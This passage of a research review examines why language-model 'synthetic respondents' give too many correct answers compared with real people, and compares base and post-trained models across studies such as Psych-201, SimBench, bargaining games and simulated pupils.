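The researchers also gave the synthetic respondents two knowledge questions from a European Commission survey of adults aged 18 and over. One asks what €1,000 will buy in a year if inflation stays at 2% (the correct answer is less than today). Both kinds of synthetic respondent did better than the public, and again the richer profiles narrowed the gap without closing it. The synthetic respondents were all modelled on people over 50, so the age difference may explain part of this result.

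### Stronger models and simpler methods

Opus 4.6 had the problem even though it is far more capable than a 14-billion-parameter model. Two further studies from 2026 compare weaker and stronger models more directly, but their questions are about attitudes, so they don't measure hyper-accuracy.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models received demographic descriptions of real people and predicted their answers to 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and 16 from the international World Values Survey. Their predictions were compared with those of a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the General Social Survey questions, the most accurate model only equalled the table. On the World Values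 Survey questions, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The stronger models had no consistent advantage, and they exaggerated differences between demographic groups at least as much as the smallest model did.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines whether a synthetic sample preserves the relationships between answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had filled in a 68-item questionnaire about change at work, engagement and performance. Their similarity score combines six properties, among them the distribution of answers and the correlations between them. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how often people give each answer and which answers go together, scored 0.82 when fitted to other employees' answers. The real answers of the 100 people the models were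 imitating scored 0.89. A simple classifier could tell almost any synthetic sample from the human one, and neither an instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real people's answers eliminated the difference.

These baselines need human data, which a researcher using simulation may not have. But anyone who already has a survey of similar people should try a lookup table or a copula first. The two studies also give little reason to expect that a more capable model will fix a synthetic sample on its own. There is even less reason to expect this for knowledge questions, since such a model will usually know more.

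### Who gets the wrong answer

The distortion most directly harms people who need to know what the public knows. An organization planning civics lessons would conclude from the synthetic survey that 2% of adults need to learn that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, when the real figure is 48%.

Pilot studies are at risk too, although Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation for them. One purpose of a pilot is to find out how difficult the questions are, because a question that everybody answers correctly can't distinguish informed people from uninformed ones. A designer who relied on the synthetic sample would throw out six of the 13 questions as far too easy, even though between 29% and 48% of real people got each of those six wrong or didn't know the answer.

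Differences between groups shrink when nearly every synthetic respondent knows the answer. Suppose 64% of one half of the population and 40% of the other half know a fact, which is 52% overall and a gap of 24 points. If 98% of a synthetic sample knows it, the gap between the halves can't exceed four points, even if everyone who misses the question belongs to the same half. A study of unequal access to information would therefore find little inequality in this sample.

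Synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences in attitudes between demographic groups, as Chapekis, Lau and colleagues note in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). For example, 97% of synthetic Hispanic respondents were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43% of Hispanic adults. Chen and colleagues found gaps between groups two to four times their real size. In the most extreme case, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. A synthetic survey covering both knowledge and attitudes might therefore show groups with the same knowledge but exaggerated differences in attitudes. When simulated respondents don't all answer a knowledge question correctly, a model that relies so heavily on demographics may well produce fewer correct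 answers for whichever group it associates with ignorance.

The least visible harm is to studies that use knowledge to explain behaviour, for instance whether people who understand interest save more. Such a study needs some respondents who understand it and some who don't. If a share p of the sample answers a question correctly, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when 52% are right and 0.02 when 98% are. The uncertainty of an estimated effect depends on this variance and on the number of respondents n:

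standard error ≈ σ / √(n × p(1 − p))

Here σ is the spread in behaviour that knowledge doesn't explain. If 98% of respondents answer correctly instead of 52%, a study needs about 13 times as many of them to estimate the effect of knowledge on behaviour with the same precision. Adding synthetic respondents, though cheap, only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves. The effect can't be estimated at all if everyone answers correctly, and almost all the demographic respondents were right about compound interest.

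Asking people to rate their own knowledge avoids the ceiling but can distort the result in the other direction. Garzón and colleagues repeated an American study in which 270 working adults had rated their knowledge of retirement planning, their focus on the future and their willingness to take financial risks. The original researchers used a regression to measure how well these ratings predicted retirement saving. Each coefficient β is the difference in saving, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in one trait when the other two are held constant. R² is the share of the variation in saving that the three traits explain together. For this part, Garzón and colleagues modelled the synthetic respondents on participants in the 2004 General Social Survey, and the richer profiles contained 465 answers on average.

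| | Knowledge (β) | Future focus (β) | Risk tolerance (β) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Seven demographic facts | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Full survey profile | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Knowledge is the strongest predictor in every row, so a researcher who only wanted to rank the three traits would have put the right one first. But the full profiles made knowledge look much more important than it is, and the effect of risk tolerance was no longer statistically significant. A government that relied on these results might spend too much on financial education. The high R² values mean that synthetic respondents are also too predictable. Real people save more or less than their attitudes suggest for many reasons that persona prompts don't include.

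The original study's main finding was a three-way interaction, meaning that the effect of each trait depends on the levels of the other two. Only the full profiles reproduced a significant one, at about half the original strength (−0.09 instead of −0.19). This is an advantage of the richer profiles, as the authors say, but other interactions didn't match the human data. The one between risk tolerance and future focus had the opposite sign, and a new one appeared between knowledge and future focus. Some of the discrepancies may reflect differences between the two groups of Americans, since the simulations are compared with published coefficients and not with answers from the same people.

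The Lithuanian data allow a cleaner comparison, because the human and synthetic answers come from the same questionnaire and matching profiles. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on synthetic respondents and used it to predict outcomes for real employees. Its average R² was −0.14, worse than predicting the average outcome for everyone. A model trained on human answers reached 0.28. They also examined seven possible indirect effects (one trait influencing another through a third) that are absent from the human data. Four were statistically significant in the synthetic samples.

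## What training and scale do to the match with human answers

Newer language models usually know more than older ones and have usually had more post-training. Either change could explain why simulated people give too many correct answers. A model that has learned the melting point of aluminium may tend to give it whoever it simulates, or it may do so only after developers reward correct answers. The wisdom-of-crowds experiment can't separate these explanations, because its GPT-3 versions probably differed in both knowledge and post-training. A better test is to compare a base model with its post-trained version, since the two have the same size and initial training.

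### What each stage of training rewards

A base model is trained to minimize the negative log-likelihood of each next word, so it does best if it gives misconceptions as often as the writers of its training text do. But those writers are not a random sample of the public. Someone who writes down the melting point of aluminium has probably looked it up, and most people who don't know it never write about it. A base model may therefore be somewhat too accurate even without post-training, as davinci was when asked for the melting point of aluminium.

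In post-training, developers usually combine the reward for approved or correct replies with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the theoretical end point of such training, which in slightly different notation is:

q(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(r(a) / λ)

Here p(a) is the probability that the base model gives to answer a, q(a) is the probability after post-training, r(a) is the reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Take the invented question from the first section, which half of people answer correctly, and suppose that the base model matches them perfectly. With λ at 0.25, two invented reward schemes have these effects:

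| | Right | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| The same, but 0.5 for "don't know" | 94% | 1% | 5% |

The last row resembles Pew's synthetic sample, in which "not sure" mostly replaced wrong answers. A developer who would rather have an assistant admit ignorance than say something false would reward answers in roughly this order. Anthropic's rewards are not public, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

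Hu and colleagues describe the same contrast with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and changes when the two are swapped. Base training minimizes Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's. If people give an answer 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.1% of the time, that answer adds 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 to the sum. Post-training minimizes the reverse, Σ q ln(q/s), where s is a target distribution that favours highly rewarded answers. An answer that the model almost never gives has a q near zero and barely affects this sum, so the model can lose most of the less popular answers without raising the sum much.

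This explanation assumes, and still needs evidence, that rewarding an assistant for its own answers also changes how the model imitates other people.

### An early comparison on survey wording

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a kind of human weakness unrelated to knowledge. People tend to agree with survey statements, and in written surveys they favour options near the top of the list. The researchers rewrote questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to trigger five such response biases, and collected 50 answers to each version from nine models. They also tested typos and scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers.

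The base models in Meta's Llama 2 series were more likely than the chat versions to change their answers after a rewording, while the chat versions reacted more to typos and scrambled letters. Where both versions of a model reacted significantly, the chat version reacted more strongly in 23 of 29 cases.

The base models did not behave like people. None of the nine models reproduced all five biases. When a question asked whether something should be "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", all three base models shifted strongly in the opposite direction from people. Size made no consistent difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The study gave an early hint that post-training changes how a model responds to a survey, but it covered only three pairs of models from one developer, so it couldn't show that base models are generally better stand-ins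 for people.

### The evidence from Psych-201

Psych-201 provides much broader evidence. Binz and colleagues assembled it through a public call on social media, and researchers from many institutions contributed transcripts of their experiments, which cover more than 200,000 participants in total. In one experiment, participants see compound words such as "airport" and press E if the word exists in English or R if it doesn't. The participant in the published example correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but also rejects "seaplane", so a good model of this person has to assign some probability to that mistake.

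The main comparisons cover three families of open models that are published in both base and post-trained versions: Qwen3 from Alibaba, Llama 3 from Meta and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Binz and colleagues scored them on participants set aside for testing, using negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The best model of all was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an average score of 1.557. This corresponds to a probability of about 21% (e^−1.557) for what the participant actually did, as a geometric mean over tasks with very different numbers of options.

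In almost every direct comparison, the base model matched human answers better than its post-trained counterpart did. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores. They calculated it for each experiment and averaged the results.

| Post-trained models compared with their base models | Average d |
|---|---|
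| Reasoning models | 0.14 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.11 |
| Vision models | 0.07 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small, since even a d of 0.2 is small by convention. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model is worse than one from the base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

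The loss may matter even though d is small, because the spread in scores presumably includes large differences in how predictable people are, which no training could remove. Centaur, a Llama model that researchers trained on an earlier, smaller version of the collection, offers a more useful comparison. On new tasks, it improved on the original Llama model by a d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. The loss in accuracy from reasoning training is therefore about half the gain from training directly on human experiments. Centaur also shows that further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like, since the effect depends on what the training rewards.

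The order of the first three rows fits the proposed mechanism, since reasoning models receive the most reward for correct answers and their match with human answers falls the most. The vision models are harder to explain, because learning to process images shouldn't make a model more correct about anything in these experiments, unless the released vision models also went through instruction tuning.

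The average gap also varies by subject, from 0.06 for economic games to 0.18 for psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, with reasoning at 0.12, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. The reasoning tasks include logic problems and spotting fraudulent emails, which have correct answers that people often miss. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from text and that reasoning training then overwrites them. For psycholinguistics, they propose that a base model is above all a model of human language, and that training it for any other purpose will make it a worse one.

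### Newer generations

Each generation of Qwen base models predicted people better than the one before, but the gap by which instruction-tuned versions trailed them grew from 0.02 to 0.16. Greater capability alone therefore did not make base models worse at predicting people. Newer base models may have improved partly because their training data included more about the experiments, but that would hardly explain the growing gap.

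The wider gap shows that post-training now removes more of the base model's ability to simulate people. This doesn't mean that the newest assistants are worse simulators than older ones. If the base model improves by more than the gap widens, the assistant built on it improves too, though more slowly than the base model.

### More than overconfidence

Overconfidence may account for part of the gap, but post-training also changes which answers a model ranks highest, as the first section described. Raising the temperature alone can't undo this, because temperature never changes the order of the answers. If a base model ranks a common mistake first and the post-trained version ranks the correct answer first, no temperature setting will make the mistake the most likely answer again.

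Prompt format also affects how well models match people. Post-trained models normally receive text in a chat format that marks who is speaking. Binz and colleagues left this format out of their main analysis because the post-trained models predicted people even less well with it, and the drop was largest for Qwen3. Someone who simulates participants through an ordinary chat interface may therefore see a larger gap than the one in the main analysis.

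Adding personas didn't close the gap with human answers. The researchers put a short interview before each transcript, in which the participant stated details such as age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect ranged from a d of −0.02 to 0.02, and it was no better in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour. However, each transcript also contains everything the participant did earlier in the session. A hundred previous responses probably reveal more about someone than their age does, so the personas may have had little to add. In a synthetic survey the model usually has no such record, so a persona could matter more.

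For the same reason, Psych-201 may understate hyper-accuracy. A model that has processed ten of a participant's mistakes can predict an eleventh from the pattern, whereas the model that simulated Ms. Huang was given none of her mistakes.

### Where post-training helps

Shapira and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions and found a case where the result reverses. They used 120 pairs from 23 model families, all with public weights, and 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value every round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality. People also negotiated prices and played ten rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, two classic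 games with fixed payoffs.

For every decision, the researchers took each model's probabilities for the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They correlated these probabilities with what people did and tallied which model in each pair had the higher correlation.

| Type of decision | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
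| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games with fixed payoffs | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with fixed payoffs | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first four rows add up to 213 wins for the base models and 22 for the post-trained ones, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. That count leaves out just over half of the possible comparisons, because the researchers dropped a pair from a game if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the permitted answers, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Without these exclusions, the base models still lead, but by a smaller margin of 380 to 100.

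Differences in prompting do not explain the base models' lead. They stayed ahead by about 5 to 1 whether both models in a pair received plain text or the chat format, which base models have never been trained to use. Across ten versions of the prompt, including some that described the player as inexperienced, selfish or guided by gut feeling, base models won 959 times out of 1,003. The lead also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion.

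A base model could win a comparison without being a good predictor. No model reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models, had a correlation of 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in people's decisions. Its post-trained version had a correlation of −0.27, so it tended to rate offers that people rejected as more likely to be accepted.

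The last two rows of the table come from games and choices without history. The 2,416 one-shot games have the same kind of payoffs as the repeated games, but each person decides only once. Post-trained models won on these by 4.1 to 1 and led in all 12 types of game. The lotteries involve no opponent. A participant might choose between a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2), worth $6.80 on average, and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1), worth $5.80. Post-trained models won on the lotteries by 2.2 to 1.

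Shapira and colleagues argue that people stay fairly close to the textbook answer in such simple decisions. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. Training towards the correct answer therefore improved models' predictions of people who mostly chose it.

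Over several rounds, people react to what the other player has done. They punish an insulting offer or stop trusting a seller who lied. Even within a single game, the closer match to people shifts from post-trained models to base models. In the first round of bargaining, before there was anything to react to, post-trained models won 61 to 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4.

This reversal rules out the simplest explanation, that post-training damages a model's knowledge of people in general, because a damaged model should do worse everywhere. The reversal also suggests that a push towards correct answers may well bring a simulation closer to people on factual questions that nine in ten of them can answer, but makes the match worse where only four in ten can.

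The argument is weak where it uses "normative" to mean both equilibrium play and behaviour that people approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, but most people would probably approve of cooperation. The one-shot results show a shift towards the equilibrium, while for the longer games the authors point to a preference for cooperative and fair behaviour that human judges would approve of. Win counts alone aren't enough to tell whether the post-trained models leaned towards equilibrium play or approved behaviour when they failed to predict bargaining. Only the shift towards the equilibrium clearly resembles hyper-accuracy.

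Other explanations are possible. Post-trained models may have an advantage in one-shot games of this kind because such games are common in textbooks. People in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games were also unknowingly playing against language models, and they might have treated human opponents differently.

### Why the two studies disagree about lotteries

Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced the match in every kind of experiment, including risky choices, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that it helped with lotteries. The measures could explain the difference. Suppose that 30%, 50% and 70% of people choose the first option in three lotteries, and that two invented models make these predictions:

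| | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Lottery 3 | Correlation with people | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 50% | 70% | | |
| Model D | 5% | 50% | 95% | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Model E | 50% | 45% | 55% | 0.5 | 0.68 |

Model D has a perfect correlation because it gets the order and the relative distances right, but its probabilities are far too extreme. Model E hardly distinguishes between the lotteries and still has the better (lower) log-likelihood. If post-trained models are like Model D and base models like Model E, both studies can be right. A researcher would then choose the post-trained model to find out which lottery is more popular and the base model to estimate how many people will pick the less popular one.

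The mixture of tasks may also matter. The economic games in Psych-201 include both the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used and repeated two-player games. If post-training helps with some games and hurts with others, the average gap would be small, and economic games did have the smallest gap of the three subjects The Decoder lists.

### Size and disagreement in SimBench

The SimBench results of Hu and colleagues at first seem to contradict both studies. The benchmark's best simulators are all post-trained, and above a certain size post-training usually raises the score. (A negative score means a worse match than an even spread over the options.)

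| Model | Parameters (billions) | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 1.2 | 16.6 |

Each doubling of a model's parameter count generally raised its score by a similar amount. Post-trained models gained more from size than base models did. For predicting human answers, small post-trained models were often worse than using no model at all.

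SimBench's contradiction with the other studies has a lot to do with how the researchers obtained the answers. Only the post-trained models stated percentages. When the researchers took word probabilities from those models too, the scores fell sharply for every model they tried, often to far below zero. Binz and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues used word probabilities for both kinds of model. In their studies the model acts as the participant, whereas in SimBench a post-trained model describes a group of participants.

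A large post-trained model can therefore hold a good deal of information about how people answer and still not answer like them. Pew's synthetic respondents were also acting rather than describing, since the model answered as one person at a time. On the two SimBench datasets that test factual knowledge, the five best models scored between 44 and 58, which is better than they did on most of the other datasets. When they estimate percentages, they evidently allow for a fair amount of human ignorance. (The score doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from too many correct answers or too few.)

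Hu and colleagues also examined how much people disagree on each question. They measured this with normalized entropy, where k is the number of options and pᵢ the share of people who choose option i:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

The entropy of people's answers to a question is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they divide evenly between the options. The researchers grouped the questions by entropy and calculated how much post-training changed the score for 13 pairs of models. On questions where people nearly all agreed, post-training raised the score by as much as 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, above which post-training lowered the score.

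With two options, an entropy of 0.8 means that people split roughly 76 to 24. The invented question from the first section has an entropy of 0.94, well inside the range where post-training worsens the match with human answers. So questions that many people get wrong tend to be the ones on which a post-trained model loses its advantage. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a misconception that 95% of people share would count as consensus. SimBench's averages don't show whether post-training helps or hurts on such questions.

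The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of post-training was −0.94 for averages over groups of questions. Individual questions are much less predictable, and in a separate regression on them, disagreement, the model and the dataset together explained only 17% of the variation in total variation distance.

A further analysis divided the average effect of post-training into two parts. Post-trained models concentrated their answers more, which lowered their scores by 1.74 points. Everything else that changed added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to a better grasp of instructions. But only the post-trained models stated percentages, which is the better method, so some of the 6.46 points could come from the method.

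OLMo 2 is one of the few model families in which the training steps can be examined separately, because its developer published a version after each one. At 13 billion parameters, the score dropped from 13.8 to −20.5 after training on example replies, then recovered to 9.4 after training on preferences between replies. The final step, which rewards answers that a program can check, raised it only to 9.6, and lowered the score by less than two points in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. If rewards for correct answers were the main cause of a poor match, this step should have lowered the score the most. The first drop is hard to interpret because the researchers switched from word probabilities to stated percentages at the same point, but it is still a reason for caution about any account that blames a single kind of reward.

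### Capability or post-training

SimBench also provides the strongest evidence against the idea that knowledge itself makes a model a bad simulator. Across eight post-trained models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic and professional knowledge, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Eight models is a very small sample, and larger models tend to be better at many things at once. Still, if knowing more necessarily made a model's answers less human, the most knowledgeable models would be unlikely to give the best estimates of how people respond.

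Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned before answering, while o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. GPT-4.1 lost about a point when prompted to think step by step. Hu and colleagues suspect that this makes models deliberate too rationally where people follow their intuition.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrower version of the claim that more capable models are less human. Post-training moves a model's own answers towards the ones its developer rewards, which makes its simulation of people less realistic where they disagree or make mistakes. Greater capability plausibly makes this shift larger, because rewarding correct answers only works if the model can find them. That would fit the wider gaps in newer Qwen generations and in larger bargaining models. It would also fit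 the savings question in the previous section, on which even a small model was hyper-accurate.

None of the three large comparisons measures hyper-accuracy directly. Negative log-likelihood and total variation distance don't depend on which answer is correct, and a correlation stays the same if a model's share of correct answers rises by ten percentage points on every question. Many of the tasks, such as bargaining or rating a joke, have no correct answer. The studies show that post-training changes the overall match with people, and the direction of the change on reasoning tasks and one-shot games is consistent with models being correct too often. A direct test would give the same factual questions to a base model and its post-trained version, by the same method, and compare each model's share of correct answers with the human share. The two factual datasets in SimBench would already allow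 this.

The comparisons also leave out the most capable models. The largest pairs have 70 to 72 billion parameters, and all come from developers who publish their models. Closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which Pew used, have no public base version, so outside researchers can't tell how much of their hyper-accuracy comes from post-training. Extrapolating from smaller models gives conflicting answers, because base models' lead in bargaining grew with size, but so did post-trained models' advantage in SimBench. Which trend matters more for a study depends on whether the model has to answer in people's place or estimate how many of them will give each answer.

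## Whether a model can answer as someone who knows less

A simulated person may give too many correct answers for any of three reasons. The model may lack information about how often people get a question wrong. It may have that information, but the persona prompt may not show what this particular person knows. Or it may have both pieces of information and still fail to suppress the correct answer. Each problem needs a different remedy. A longer persona prompt, for example, won't help if the model gives the melting point of aluminium even when the prompt says the person has never heard it.

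Two tests can distinguish these reasons. Researchers can ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer, without having it play anyone. They can also say in the prompt that the simulated person doesn't know a fact, or believes something false, and check whether the model still gives the correct answer.

| Why simulated people are right too often | Percentages the model states | Answers once the prompt specifies what the person doesn't know |
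|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know how often people err | Too many correct | Realistic |
| The persona prompt contains too little | Realistic | Realistic |
| The model can't hold back the answer | Realistic | Too many correct |

A model can have more than one of these problems at once, but a short persona prompt does not cause hyper-accuracy on its own. If a model knew that 52% of people know a fact, and nothing else about Ms. Huang, it could give her the right answer with a probability of 52%, and about 52% of the whole sample would answer correctly. But if it gives everyone the most likely answer, the whole sample will seem to know the fact. Pew's results suggested, though not conclusively, that the model also favours correct answers that most people don't give.

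### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared what models state about a group with how they answer as its members. They used 100 questions from Pew surveys, 100 from international surveys, and 235 books that 346 people had rated by how likely they were to read them. For each question, they knew the real distribution of answers within a group, such as Democrats or women. They got each model's version of this distribution in up to three ways, by asking for percentages, asking for a list of 30 answers, or reading off the model's probabilities for a single answer. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real distribution.

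| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Stated percentages were the most accurate for every model. The word probabilities, which determine a simulated respondent's answer, were less accurate than an even spread over the options (0.363). The lists also contain sampling error, since 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. This accounts for part of the gap between the first two columns.

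A distance of 0.23 is still a large error. On the Pew questions and the books, crowd workers who guessed the distributions averaged a distance of 0.250, and GPT-4 averaged 0.204. The model was only a little better than an ordinary person at guessing what other people think.

Jang and colleagues put the target distribution in the prompt, so the model didn't need to know it beforehand. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, its answer switched to B, so it had taken the numbers into account. Across eight ways of requesting one answer at a time, including step-by-step reasoning and an explicit sampling procedure, the average distance from the targets stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. With two prompts that asked for the whole distribution at once, it was 0.03. *Sample What You Say* likewise reports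 that better prompts and changes to the random draw only partly close the gap.

Jang and colleagues also sampled each published stage of OLMo 2 in the same way, which avoids the change of method that made the SimBench results for this family hard to interpret. The model sampled less accurately after every stage of training, though rewards for correct answers added the least error. Its distance from the targets rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after rewards for checkable answers.

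These experiments used opinions and random draws, so they show answer collapse, not hyper-accuracy. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) connects the two. It simulated people one at a time from the profiles of 2,414 World Values Survey respondents, and the simulated answers bunched together more in scenarios that had a single normatively correct answer (a correlation of 0.55). Asking the model for the whole distribution instead raised the spread of answers from about half the human spread to roughly a third more than it. If the same happened with a fact that nine in ten people know, the simulation would underestimate how many people know it.

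Models can also predict an experiment's outcome much better than they can reproduce it by simulating the participants. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether models get the direction of known human effects right, first by asking them to predict it and then by having them simulate participants. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when predicting and 0.453 when simulating. Depending on the model, the simulated effect went in the wrong direction in 21% to 35% of cases.

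The evidence that models can estimate how often people err is more mixed on questions of fact. The best models' stated percentages did fairly well on SimBench's two factual datasets. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found much weaker results on exam questions. They gave 21 models the questions and correct answers from four exams, asked how difficult students would find each question, and compared the models' rankings with one based on real students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. On the American medical licensing exam, the average was 0.13. The estimates also bunched towards the easy end, so the models overestimated what students can do. At least for specialist exams, models do lack some information about where people fail.

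### Simulated students

Li and colleagues also had the models take the exams directly, and then again as weak, average and strong students. The exams included 667 medical questions, 793 on English reading, 1,338 on reading and writing from the SAT (an American college admission test) and 1,385 on SAT mathematics. The researchers gave little description of what a weak student is like because they wanted to know how the models understood the idea.

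Playing a weak or strong student typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 94.6% of the medical questions right as itself, 93.9% as a weak student and 94.6% as a strong one. The paper reports that accuracy generally moved in the expected direction, but its figures barely support this for weak students. Across 21 models and four exams, playing a weak student lowered the score in 47 cases and raised it in 35. GPT-4.1 did slightly better as a weak student on all four exams. Occasionally the drop was larger, and Llama 2 13B lost 5.5 points on the medical questions.

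These prompts contained so little that we can't tell from the result whether the model needed more information or couldn't have used it. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tried more specific instructions. Their human data are 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who read short texts and answered questions about them. The texts contained the information pupils needed, so the questions tested reading rather than memory. The basic prompt told the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and added that the student might not always be right.

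The real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. The six models scored between 95.6% and 98.5% when answering as pupils, and OpenAI's and Google's more capable models scored higher than their cheaper ones. Translating the prompt into Norwegian made almost no difference. Simulated pupils who guessed at random got 37.8% right, but the distribution of their scores was closer to the real pupils' than any model's was.

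Balog and Bakken then gave two of the models a new prompt describing a below-average reader who gets about 65–70% of questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. Llama 3.3 70B still scored about 96%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about seven points of the pupils' average. So a model can sometimes lower its accuracy when asked, but researchers can't rely on it. Withholding the text worked better for Llama, which came within four points of the pupils when it had to answer from only four facts it had extracted earlier.

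### Why the right number of mistakes is not enough

Suppose 90% of pupils answer one question correctly and 50% answer another correctly, for an average of 70%. A model that follows an instruction to be wrong 30% of the time might score 70% on both. Its average matches the pupils' average, but a teacher who used the simulation would conclude that the questions are equally hard.

Balog and Bakken created this situation on purpose by taking the near-perfect answers of two models and randomly making just under 30% of the correct ones wrong. The average score then matched the pupils', and the spread of individual scores came fairly close. But the order of the questions by difficulty barely matched the pupils' order, with rank correlations of 0.07 and 0.09, compared with 0.85 between two separate halves of the real pupils. Gemini's deliberate mistakes reached 0.32, which was better than random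 mistakes but far below the agreement between real pupils.

The wrong answers can also be unrealistic. Many people who get the savings question wrong make the simple-interest mistake, and a teacher couldn't learn what to explain from a simulation that produced some arbitrary sum instead. In the mathematics simulations of *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), the most common wrong answer among simulated students matched the most common one among real students on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. This is modestly better than chance, although the same simulations predicted quite well how hard each question was. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) asked models which of three wrong answers students choose most often. The best model was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The two studies used different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they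 suggest that models can identify only some of the common mistakes, even when they aren't asked to simulate students.

Using a less capable model doesn't reliably solve this. *Take Out Your Calculators* found that models weaker at mathematics mostly simulated students better. But *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) gives an example of a wrong answer that many students choose and to which a model with half a billion parameters assigns almost no probability. A weak model's mistakes aren't necessarily the ones people make. Base models may do better. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, they reproduce many typical false beliefs and faulty methods, though usually less often than people do.

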